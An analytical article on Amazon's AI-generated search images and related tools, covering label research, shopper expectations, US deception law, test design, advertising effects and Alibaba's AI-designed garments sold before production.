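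An Amazon representative replied on 5 June by pointing to the "AI image" label and the line "Find products that look like these AI images", according to Android Central's *Amazon clears the air about its AI-generated images*. 9to5Google had already quoted this line on launch day, so Amazon did not add it in response to the criticism. Weisberger (2026) repeated the line the same afternoon in *Amazon uses AI to invent products you can’t buy*. But the text of Amazon's announcement does not mention a label, so people who read only the announcement could easily assume there was none. Android Authority later revised its launch-day article to emphasise the labels.

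The words "AI image" indicate how a picture was made, but not whether a shopper can buy what it shows. Some AI images on Amazon have shown items that customers could order. Bellingcat's *Don’t Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* (2025) described artisan mugs that sellers advertised with AI images on several platforms, including Amazon, and the mugs that arrived looked little like the pictures. A shopper who has seen such listings might take "AI image" to mean an AI-made picture of a real dress. The longer line is clearer because it refers to products that look like the images, but it doesn't state outright that the pictured dress may not be for sale anywhere.

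### Whether people notice AI labels

There seem to be no published tests of Amazon's label. Researchers have tested labels on news pictures, advertisements and social media posts, with very different results.

In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults a real news article about protests in California. Some saw the original press photo and others a closely matched AI-generated version, each with or without a label underneath giving its source. The researchers then asked whether the image was AI-generated, and participants had to answer yes or no. Of those who saw the AI-generated version, 45.8% said yes when it had no label, and only 51.6% did when it had one.

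MediaScience, an advertising research company, tested labels for a video ad on 900 people in the US, Marketing Dive reported. Without a label, 36% knew that the ad was AI-generated. An icon shown throughout raised this to 38%, and text shown throughout raised it to 49%.

Some people would have said "AI" without any label, so these percentages overstate how many learned it from the label. A rough estimate assumes that everyone who took in the label said "AI" and that everyone else answered as they would have without it:

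share informed by the label = (share saying "AI" with the label − share without it) ÷ (1 − share without it)

| Picture and label | Said "AI" without label | Said "AI" with label | Informed by the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| News image, line of text underneath | 45.8% | 51.6% | 11% |
| Video ad, icon throughout | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| Video ad, text in seconds 4 to 6 | 36% | 40% | 6% |
| Video ad, text in the first 3 seconds | 36% | 46% | 16% |
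| Video ad, text throughout | 36% | 49% | 20% |

The estimates are imprecise, especially for the video ad. If MediaScience split its participants evenly, each group had about 180 people, and a difference of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The icon therefore had no detectable effect, although participants preferred icons to the other kinds of label.

*Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* describes a third experiment, which had a very different outcome. The 1,533 participants, all in the US, were divided into three groups, one of which saw a picture of a flood, wildfire or hurricane labelled "created by artificial intelligence". Only 34 people in that group failed to identify the picture as AI-generated, about 7% if the three groups were equal in size. The picture accompanied a short call to action, so the label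 was probably harder to overlook than a line under a photo in a news article.

Amazon's label has something in common with both. It is a few small words on a busy screen, and the shopper is focused on finding a shirt. But she has to look at the images to choose one, and the label is next to them. She also needs to remember the label only until she taps, while the news readers had to remember theirs until they had finished the article and decided whether to request a newsletter.

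People can take in a label quickly when it is in front of them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports a lab study in which 30 people looked at real and AI-generated faces while researchers recorded their brain activity and eye movements. The labels drew attention early, and brain responses varied with the label but not with whether the face was real.

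The label's wording is probably not the main difficulty. A review of earlier work in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Deepfake" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports, from two large experiments, that labels about how content was made can inform people without making them less likely to engage with it. This would suit Amazon, which wants shoppers to know that the pictured dress is generated and still tap on it.

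### Mistaking real products for generated ones

Shoppers could also mistake real photos for AI-generated ones. In the UK experiment, 47.2% of people who saw the real press photo without a credit said it was AI-generated, slightly more than the share who said this about the unlabelled AI image. Even among those who saw the photo with the photographer's credit, 42.9% said it was AI-generated. If shoppers get used to seeing invented products under the search bar, they may start to doubt the catalogue photos too, and the mugs show that this doubt is sometimes justified.

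Such doubts could affect trust in the shop. Adena and colleagues found that people who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to request the news outlet's newsletter than people who believed it was real, whichever image they had seen. They also thought the outlet was of lower quality. But people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its picture. To avoid this bias, the researchers used only differences in belief caused by the random assignment of images and labels. Belief that the image was AI-generated still lowered the outlet's perceived quality, but the effect on newsletter requests was too uncertain to interpret. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group requested the newsletter, so using an AI image made no clear difference on average.

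A shopper who mistakes an AI-generated dress for a real one will probably notice that it is missing from the results. At worst, she buys a similar dress without looking closely, thinking it is the one she tapped.

### A terracotta sofa that nobody sells

A shopper who understands the label can still want a product she can't buy. Android Authority asked what happens if she loves a preview but the clothes on sale fall short of it. Weisberger complained of "a perfect-looking product that nobody sells". In PPC Land's example, an image of a terracotta linen sofa with clean, angular legs leads to a page of alternatives that match it only loosely.

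Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose a shop sells 2,000 sofas, of which 3% are terracotta, 10% are linen and 15% have angular legs. If these features occur independently of each other, the shop can expect to have:

| Sofas with | Expected number |
|---|---|
| All three features | 0.9 |
| Terracotta linen, but different legs | 5.1 |
| Terracotta and angular legs, but another fabric | 8.1 |
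| Linen and angular legs, but another colour | 29.1 |

About 42 sofas have two of the three features, and fewer than one has all three. In Walmart's counts, partial matches also far outnumbered closer ones, which suggests that real catalogues are similar. Most of the 42 sofas are the wrong colour, which the shopper will see at once. The wrong fabric is more likely to cause trouble, because polyester can look like linen in a small photo and she may not find out until the sofa arrives.

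The shopper could have typed "terracotta linen sofa with angular legs" without any image and found the same near misses. The image makes a full match less likely by adding details she didn't ask for. Suppose the model draws narrow arms, and seeing them makes her want them. If one sofa in four has narrow arms, the expected number of full matches falls from 0.9 to about 0.2.

Whether a generated image leads to disappointment depends on what a shopper had already imagined. Suppose she would rate the sofa she imagined 7 out of 10, the generated one 9 and the best real one 8. The real sofa is better than she had hoped for, but once she has seen the image, it is only second best. If she had already imagined a 9, the image doesn't raise her expectations, and it may even help by showing her early on that she has to compromise.

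Unless Amazon has the pictured sofa made to order, it can only offer her similar ones. She also finds this out before paying, when she can still check their photos, measurements and reviews. The people who ordered the mugs found out only when the parcel arrived.

### Experiments with shoppers

Most research on AI-generated product pictures is about sellers who use them to show real goods. In *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology*, Cheng and Nam (2026) asked 200 people in the US to imagine buying clothes online. Each saw a picture of a woman in a black dress or a black T-shirt. Half were told the model was AI-generated and half were told she was human, but both groups saw the same AI-generated pictures.

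For the dress, the AI label raised the average score from 4.13 to 6.01 for worry about whether the product would perform as expected. People also found the model eerier. For the T-shirt, the worry score was 4.20 with the AI label and 3.77 with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Cheng and Nam's explanation is that people buy a dress partly to express who they are, so the person wearing it matters more.

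Each of the four groups had only about 50 people, and there was only one picture of each garment. The label described the woman, not the clothes. An AI-generated picture in a listing is reasonable to worry about because the picture is supposed to be evidence of what will arrive, whereas a generated image in Amazon's search bar isn't evidence about any particular dress.

However, a label that makes people more sceptical could also lower their expectations. *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion* found that people rated AI-generated clothing designs as less attractive and less authentic when they knew AI had made them. A shopper who notices Amazon's label might likewise think less of the generated sofa and be happier with a real one. She might also be less likely to tap the image, which would give Amazon a reason to keep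 the label small.

Other results give Amazon less reason to worry about a prominent label. In the MediaScience test, about 70% of people who saw a text label liked the ad, compared with 63% of those who saw no label and 56% of those who saw the icon. MediaScience has its own AI video platform, though, so it has an interest in showing that labels do no harm. In *AI Disclosure in Advertising*, Yoo and Park (2026) tracked people's eyes as they looked at Instagram-style ads. An AI label shifted their attention from the model's face to the product, where a clothes shop would want it. But the label also reduced the intention to buy among people who tend to think abstractly.

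The closest evidence on returns concerns augmented reality, which lets shoppers use a phone to see a product on themselves or in their own room. *The Influence of Augmented Reality on Consumers’ Product Returns in Online Retailing* combined existing data with two lab experiments. The technology could reduce returns when it showed a product's size accurately, but it inflated expectations when it didn't. A sofa in a generated image has no true size, so the image can't help a shopper judge whether a real one will fit. But the image also does less harm than an inaccurate preview, because it isn't presented as the sofa the shopper is about to buy.

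### The US test for deception

US federal law prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves a statement, an omission or conduct that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
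3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

It is enough for the FTC to show that the practice misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone.

A generated image could mislead shoppers by implying that Amazon sells the pictured item. Amazon's best defence is that its label and longer line of text both appear beside the image. *AI-Generated Advertising* (2026), a guide by the US law firm Loeb & Loeb, notes that regulators have traditionally preferred disclosures to appear where consumers encounter the potentially misleading content.

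The guide also warns that an AI label does not excuse a false message about a product. Its main example is a Supreme Court case against Colgate-Palmolive over a commercial in which shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper that was really a prop. The commercial presented this fake demonstration as proof of what a particular product could do, whereas a generated image of a shirt is not presented as proof of anything about a shirt on sale. The comparison would be much closer if Amazon put the generated image on a seller's listing.

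The news experiment suggests that many people miss a small label, but a shopper who doesn't realise that an image is AI-generated won't necessarily believe that she can buy the item. To find out whether a significant minority of shoppers are misled, a survey would have to ask them whether they expected to find the pictured product for sale.

On materiality, Amazon could argue that shoppers see the real products before they buy. This would help but might not be enough, because under the 1983 statement a seller may break the law by making first contact through deception, even if the buyer learns the truth before buying. An image could therefore be material if it led a shopper to tap when they otherwise would not have.

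On the available evidence, the case against Amazon looks weak, mainly because the longer line tells shoppers to expect products that only resemble the images. Loeb & Loeb know of no cases directly about AI-generated depictions of products, so the outcome is hard to predict. The test would not cover a shopper who knows the sofa is generated and is only disappointed by the real ones, because nobody has misled her.

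### What an A/B test could show

Amazon could find out how common each problem is by randomly assigning shoppers to four versions of the search bar:

- no pictures
- catalogue photos
- generated images with the present label
- generated images with a larger label stating that the pictured item may not be for sale

If many shoppers mistake the images for products, the larger label should reduce abandoned searches, in which people leave without opening a listing. If the main problem is raised expectations, the larger label should make little difference, and both groups shown generated images should abandon more searches than the group shown catalogue photos.

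Amazon would also need to see whether people keep using the images, because many will tap one at first out of curiosity. If they find the results useful, they should still be tapping images several weeks later.

A higher return rate is easy to misread because shoppers may also be keeping more purchases. Suppose 1,000 shoppers without pictures place 100 orders and return 20, while 1,000 shoppers with generated images place 110 orders and return 25. The share of orders returned rises from 20% to about 23%, but shoppers keep 85 purchases instead of 80. Amazon should therefore compare both returns and kept purchases per shopper, including shoppers who bought nothing.

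Most shopping visits don't end in a purchase, so differences in purchase rates are hard to detect. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments with generative AI in online retail. In one comparison, based on 714,872 observations, the share of visits that led to a purchase was 1.73% lower in relative terms with the AI version. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 5.5%, so even with this large sample, it is unclear whether the AI raised or lowered the purchase rate.

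A common rule of thumb gives the number of observations needed in each group as 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the usual rate and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The rates below are assumptions:

| Measure | Usual rate | Difference to detect | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned searches | 50% | 1 percentage point | 40,000 searches |
| Returned orders | 20% | 1 percentage point | 25,600 orders |
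| Visits with a purchase | 0.4% | 0.008 percentage points | about 10 million visits |

At a conversion rate of 0.4%, 25,600 orders would require 6.4 million visits. Amazon has enough customers for tests of this size. Outside researchers could use a mock shopping app to study abandoned searches and ask participants whether they thought the pictured products were for sale. But they would need a retailer's cooperation to measure returns.

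## What sellers and advertisers stand to gain or lose

Many sellers pay Amazon to show their products to people who search for particular words. A shopper who taps a generated image may never finish typing those words, so sellers have reason to care what Amazon shows on the page that opens after the tap. Amazon has reason to care too, since it earned $78 billion from advertising in the twelve months to September 2026.

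### How words decide which ads appear

Many of the paid results in an Amazon search are Sponsored Products, which are ads for single listings. The seller pays when someone clicks. According to Amazon Ads' *A simple guide to effective targeting with Sponsored Products*, sellers most often place these ads by bidding on keywords, which Amazon then compares with what shoppers type. The seller chooses how strict the comparison should be. For a seller who bids on "cowl neck top", the choice works like this:

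| Match type | "cowl neck top" | "black cowl neck top" | "shirt with a draped collar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: the same words in the same order | yes | no | no |
| Phrase: the keyword with other words around it | yes | yes | no |
| Broad: any order, with synonyms and related terms | yes | yes | possibly |

The vocabulary gap affects ads as well as ordinary results. Amazon Ads recommends bidding the most on exact matches because they tend to lead to the most purchases per click. Sellers who follow this advice bid the most to reach shoppers who already know the right term. Broad match can reach some shoppers who don't. In Amazon's example, an ad with the keyword "sneakers" may appear when someone searches for "foam runners".

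Sellers can also place ads without choosing keywords. With automatic targeting, Amazon picks suitable searches based on the product's listing and earlier searches. With product targeting, the seller names other products, and the ad can appear on those products' pages or in search results where they rank near the top.

### What could change after a tap

Amazon has not said how it chooses ads for the page that opens after a tap, or whether that page carries ads at all. PPC Land inferred that keyword bids would become less closely tied to what shoppers do if more of them tapped images instead of completing a search. That is plausible, but the effect on a seller depends on what Amazon uses in place of the finished search:

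- Amazon could use the words typed so far, in which case a shopper who has typed "shirt with a draped collar" would see the same ads as if she had pressed the search button.
- It could translate the picture into a term such as "cowl neck top", so that sellers who bid on the term would also reach people who don't know it.
- It could choose ads to go with the products on the page, as product targeting already does, and ignore keywords.

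An ad's reach could depend heavily on how Amazon matches ads to a tapped image. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 shoppers a day want a cowl-neck top. Without the images, 600 would type "cowl neck top" and 400 would describe it in other words, so an exact-match ad could reach 600 people. With the images, 30% of each group tap one, and those who know the term do so before they finish typing it. If Amazon matches ads to the unfinished words or ignores keywords, the ad would reach only 420 people, a loss of 30%. If Amazon translates the picture into "cowl neck top", the ad would reach 720, a gain of 20%.

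Amazon and Google already show shopping ads to people who haven't typed a search. Sponsored Products appear on Amazon's product pages, and Amazon Ads' *Helping customers discover new selection with Sponsored Products* announced their extension to other companies' sites and apps, including Pinterest. Google has shown shopping ads in Google Lens since October 2024, as PPC Land noted when Amazon launched Lens Live.

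Amazon has been much clearer about ads in its shopping assistant. Eight days after Amazon announced the generated images, Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) told sellers that their existing campaigns could automatically appear in Alexa for Shopping, but did not mention the images.

PPC Land also asked whether Amazon would sell ads among the suggestions under the search bar. It noted that Amazon began charging for another AI format in March 2026, after a trial period. In that format, suggested questions about a product or brand open a conversation with the assistant. A generated image has no seller who could pay for it, but Amazon could sell the space beside it for a catalogue photo. Amazon has not announced a plan to do so.

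### Which listings image matching favours

If Amazon matches a tapped image with products by comparing embeddings, a listing's photo matters more than in a text search. A listing without "cowl neck" in its title could still appear if its photo shows the collar clearly, and it could rank above one with a carefully worded title but a dark, cluttered photo.

A seller's photo can lower the ranking of a good match, as the sofa from the earlier examples shows. The shopper taps a generated image with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). One seller has exactly that sofa but photographed it beside a white floor lamp, which gives the photo the embedding (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Another seller photographed a sofa of a somewhat different shape on a plain background, and that photo has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine similarities are 0.82 for the first seller and 0.96 for the second, so the second sofa ranks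 higher although it is the worse match.

A real system would probably reduce this problem by isolating the main object or using the other photos in the listing. Titles may also still matter. Adding them to the index of catalogue photos improved results in Amazon's 2024 tests, so sellers have reason to take care with their text.

Image matching favours products whose appeal is visible, such as a sofa with a woven side panel. It can't measure how long a sofa will last, though Amazon could still use reviews and sales to order the results. It also favours whatever the text-to-image model tends to draw. If the model usually draws beige sofas for people who type only "three-seat sofa", sellers of beige sofas will get more visitors than sellers of green ones, even if the shoppers had no colour in mind. Over time, sellers might stock more beige sofas because those sell better, which would make it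 look as if shoppers prefer beige in Amazon's data.

Sellers can type a few descriptions into the app, look at the generated images, and take their own photos in the same style. This is harmless if it means better lighting and a plainer background. But a seller could use AI to make the product itself look more like the generated image, which would mislead shoppers as the AI pictures of artisan mugs do.

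The value of a high rank depends on how many products shoppers look at. PPC Land cited research by Workflow Labs which found that Rufus, the former shopping assistant, narrowed roughly 50 results to about five. PPC Land expected the new visual tools to narrow them further. It is unclear whether the generated images will do so, because tapping one leads to a set of similar products and Amazon has not disclosed how many.

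### How "Shop by style" chooses products

Amazon decides which products go together in the "Shop by style" collages. Each collage leads to a page where a shopper can buy the items, look at similar ones or swipe to another style.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Adds AI Image Search to Its Shopping App* described this as starting from an outfit instead of a product. It could help sellers of things the shopper never searched for. A collage for a silk shirt might include trousers and a handbag, whose sellers would have had little reason to bid on "silk shirt". To show how seeing something can make a person want to buy it, PYMNTS quoted its own chief executive, Karen Webster, who went shopping for a blue blazer and came home with a pink skirt. A seller of blue blazers could lose a sale this way.

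Amazon has not published its rules for including products in a collage. Sellers don't know whether Amazon considers sales, reviews, photos or profit, whether advertising with Amazon improves their chances, or how often the selection changes. If Amazon has 600 silk shirts and shows a different one in each of ten collages, the other 590 are left out until the selection changes.

Brands can already pay to show a group of products at the top of the search results. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Brands* describes ads that present a brand through video, images or collections of products and link to its store page or listings. The brand supplies the pictures for these ads. In "Shop by style", Amazon's AI makes the collage, and Amazon has not announced a way for a brand to object to being shown next to a cheaper rival.

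### Amazon's advertising and assistant figures

*Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) compiles Amazon's advertising revenue for the last six quarters. The generated images became available four weeks before the end of the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Growth in a year, without currency effects |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $15.69 billion | 22% |
| Q3 2025 | $17.70 billion | 22% |
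| Q4 2025 | $21.32 billion | 22% |
| Q1 2026 | $17.24 billion | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | $19.81 billion | 26% |
| Q3 2026 | $19.64 billion | 12% |

Prime Day, Amazon's annual sales event, fell in July in 2025 but in June in 2026 for most large countries (Amazon, 2026). This moved advertising from the third quarter to the second, so the third-quarter slowdown should not be blamed on the images. Over the two quarters combined, which removes most of this effect, advertising revenue grew by about 18%, from $33.39 billion to $39.45 billion. That is still below the earlier 22%, but Amazon also mentioned other timing factors without naming them.

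These totals cannot show what the images contributed because, as Rijo notes, Amazon counts ads in its shop together with those on other sites and on Prime Video, its streaming service. Even a noticeable effect on searches for clothes and furniture would be hard to find in totals this large.

A small effect could still be worth a lot of money, because 1% of a year's advertising revenue is $780 million. At the earlier estimate of about 1.3 cents in chip rental for 16 pictures per search, 100 million such searches a day would cost roughly $475 million a year, or 0.6% of advertising revenue. Amazon would probably pay less than the rental price to use its own chips, and any extra product sales would help cover the cost.

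Amazon reports that more than 400 million customers used its assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the twelve months to October 2026, and that their interactions with it rose 570% in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Amazon put the gap in spending per order between US customers who use the assistant and those who don't at just over 40% in July, and Jassy put it at 50% in October. The assistant is a separate tool from the generated images, so these numbers don't measure the images either.

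The figures help explain why Amazon wants people to start their searches in its own app. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, an AI agent from Meta that shops on a user's behalf. An agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user the surrounding ads. According to Constantin, Jassy told analysts that few customers shopped through outside agents yet and that these agents were not why advertising growth had slowed. Shoppers who use Google's visual tools to work out what they want may also buy it somewhere other than Amazon, and Amazon's generated images give them a reason to work it out in its app instead.

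### Lens Live in other companies' shops

People can also use Amazon's camera search while standing in a rival's shop. Amazon's guide to Lens suggests taking photos "while you're out and about", though it doesn't mention competitors' shops. PPC Land thinks Amazon designed Lens Live for a shopper who points her phone at a jacket in a boutique, reads the assistant's summary and puts a cheaper alternative in her Amazon cart.

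Showrooming means looking at goods in a shop and then buying them online. The shop pays for the rent, staff and stock, but Amazon may get the sale. Before Lens Live, Amazon customers could already do this by scanning a barcode, which works well for boxed goods such as toasters. Lens Live makes it easier with clothes, lamps and other things that people recognise by their looks.

PPC Land adds that Amazon carries no inventory risk for the products it shows in this situation. That is true of independent sellers' goods, but Amazon also sells its own stock and bears the risk for that.

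The boutique has some advantages. The shopper can try on its jacket and take it home at once, while Lens Live may find only one that looks similar, in a fabric she hasn't touched. Amazon may also charge more. Amazon has published no figures on how often people use Lens Live in shops or what they do next, so the threat to other retailers is a reasonable guess.

### What taps could reveal about unmet demand

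A shop's sales records show what people bought from its existing range. Taps on generated images could also show what they would have liked to buy, because the pictures are not limited to products that exist. Amazon could look for such gaps as follows:

1. It groups the tapped images by their embeddings, so that similar designs are counted together.
2. For each group, it checks how similar the closest product on sale is.
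3. It then checks how many of the shoppers bought something.

A design may be worth making if many shoppers tap its image but few buy anything, and no existing product closely matches it. For example, 200 of every 10,000 shoppers who tap an image of a beige sofa might buy one, while only 50 of every 10,000 who tap an image of a terracotta linen sofa with angular legs buy anything. If a manufacturer made the terracotta sofa and it sold as well as the beige ones, it could expect about 150 more sales for every 10,000 shoppers who tap the image.

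The true number could be much lower. The generated sofa has no price, and a shopper who likes it may not want to pay $2,000 for it. Amazon also chooses which images she sees. If the model draws angular legs on every terracotta sofa, shoppers who tap on one will appear to want angular legs even if they don't care about the legs. Amazon could partly correct for this by varying the legs at random and comparing how often shoppers tap each version when they see it.

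Typed searches already provide some of this information. Amazon Ads says its keyword recommendations are based partly on what customers search for and how often those searches lead to sales. Many searches for "terracotta linen sofa" with few purchases would reveal the same gap without any pictures. Taps are more useful for details that shoppers find hard to describe, such as the drape of a collar.

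Amazon has not announced that it uses taps in this way or that it will share the data with sellers. In its June post, Amazon describes the images only as a way to find existing products. If it did collect such data, sellers would want to know who could see it, because Amazon competes with them through its own brands.

### Alibaba's clothes that exist only as pictures

Alibaba has gone further and let merchants sell clothes that exist only as generated pictures. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sell It Before You Make It*, describe how this works:

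1. A merchant types a list of features, such as "dress, v-neck, slim-fit, long sleeves". The system suggests professional terms, which helps merchants who don't know the right word.
2. A text-to-image model produces several pictures of the garment, worn by a person who doesn't exist either.
3. The merchant picks the pictures she likes, or changes the description and tries again.
4. She puts the chosen design on sale, and customers order it.
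5. If orders pass a set number, she has it made. If they don't, she can refund the customers instead.

The merchants' choices also train the system. A model scores each picture by taking the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the description and the picture, then adjusting it for the merchant's usual style and price level. It converts the scores for a group of pictures into predicted shares with the formula Amazon used to train its encoders, here with a temperature of 1.

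If four pictures have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their predicted shares are 36%, 30%, 18% and 16%. If the merchant picked the first two, the ideal shares are 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, and training moves the predictions towards them. The image model is trained on the same kind of choices, to make pictures like the chosen ones more likely than all the rejected ones in the group. Two shops that enter the same description can therefore get pictures of different dresses. In one example, a shop with a minimalist style got a dress with bell sleeves, and a shop with a more luxurious style got one with sequins.

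Eight fashion experts rated AI-generated and human-designed items from 0 to 2 without knowing which was which. The AI items scored 1.67 overall and the human designs 1.77. The gap was widest for craft design, where the AI items scored 1.45 and the human designs 1.76.

Customers responded more favorably than the experts did. Compared with other items in the same shops, the AI-designed items had a click-through rate 17.81% higher in search and 13.35% higher in recommendations, and a conversion rate 17.27% higher, all in relative terms. If the conversion rate here means purchases per click, the AI-designed items received roughly 38% more orders per appearance in search (1.1781 × 1.1727 ≈ 1.38).

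Comparing items within the same shop rules out the possibility that the AI items did better only because better shops used more AI. But the comparison was not an A/B test, and the AI items may have differed from the others in price, type or age. Lin and colleagues suggest that the AI items succeeded because their pictures looked better than the photos many small shops can afford, and because merchants could launch a design within days instead of months, while it was still in fashion. If the better pictures explain most of the gain, a shop could get much of the benefit by improving the photos of its existing clothes.

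The system also moves some of the risk from merchants to customers. In a hypothetical example, a merchant lists 100 dress designs and makes only those that get at least 50 orders. Ten designs get 200 orders each and the other 90 get ten each. The merchant has no unsold dresses, but 900 of the 2,900 orders, or 31%, are refunded. Lin and colleagues do not report the real refund rate, and the higher conversion rate may include refunded orders.

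### Amazon's printed designs

Amazon launched its own service for designing products with AI on 8 June 2026, five days after it announced the generated images. The service was available to all US customers at launch (PPC Land, 2026). Customers describe an idea to Alexa for Shopping, such as their dog in a space suit, and get a free design within seconds. They can change it by typing or by choosing from suggested edits, and can send it to friends, who can order it themselves. When someone places an order, Merch on Demand, Amazon's printing service, prints the design on a product and ships it.

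Customers can choose drinkware (tumblers and water bottles) or clothing such as T-shirts, polo shirts, hoodies and tank tops, and Amazon plans to add more products. The AI designs only the print, so customers can't use it to change the shape of a garment, for example by giving a T-shirt a cowl neck.

| | Alibaba's system | Amazon's custom printing |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the design | The merchant | The customer |
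| What the AI designs | The whole garment | The print on a standard product |
| When production starts | After enough orders | After a single order |
| If few people order | The merchant can refund them | Amazon still makes the item |

Amazon can make a single item because it only has to print on a product that already exists. A new dress needs a pattern, fabric and sewing instructions, which are worth preparing only if enough people will buy it. Lin and colleagues explain that Alibaba's system concentrates on fashion because factories can make such items from a picture of the design. But a picture of the front of a dress doesn't show the back, the lining or the seams, so someone still has to decide on those, and the experts rated the AI items lowest on craft design.

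Some home goods could probably be made the same way as printed T-shirts. A cushion cover, a curtain or a printed rug has a known shape and needs only a new pattern. A sofa is much harder to make from a picture, which doesn't specify the frame, the exact dimensions or how much weight the sofa can bear. In many places, its materials also have to pass fire safety tests. Electrical goods such as lamps need safe wiring. Amazon has not offered to make any of the products in its generated search images.
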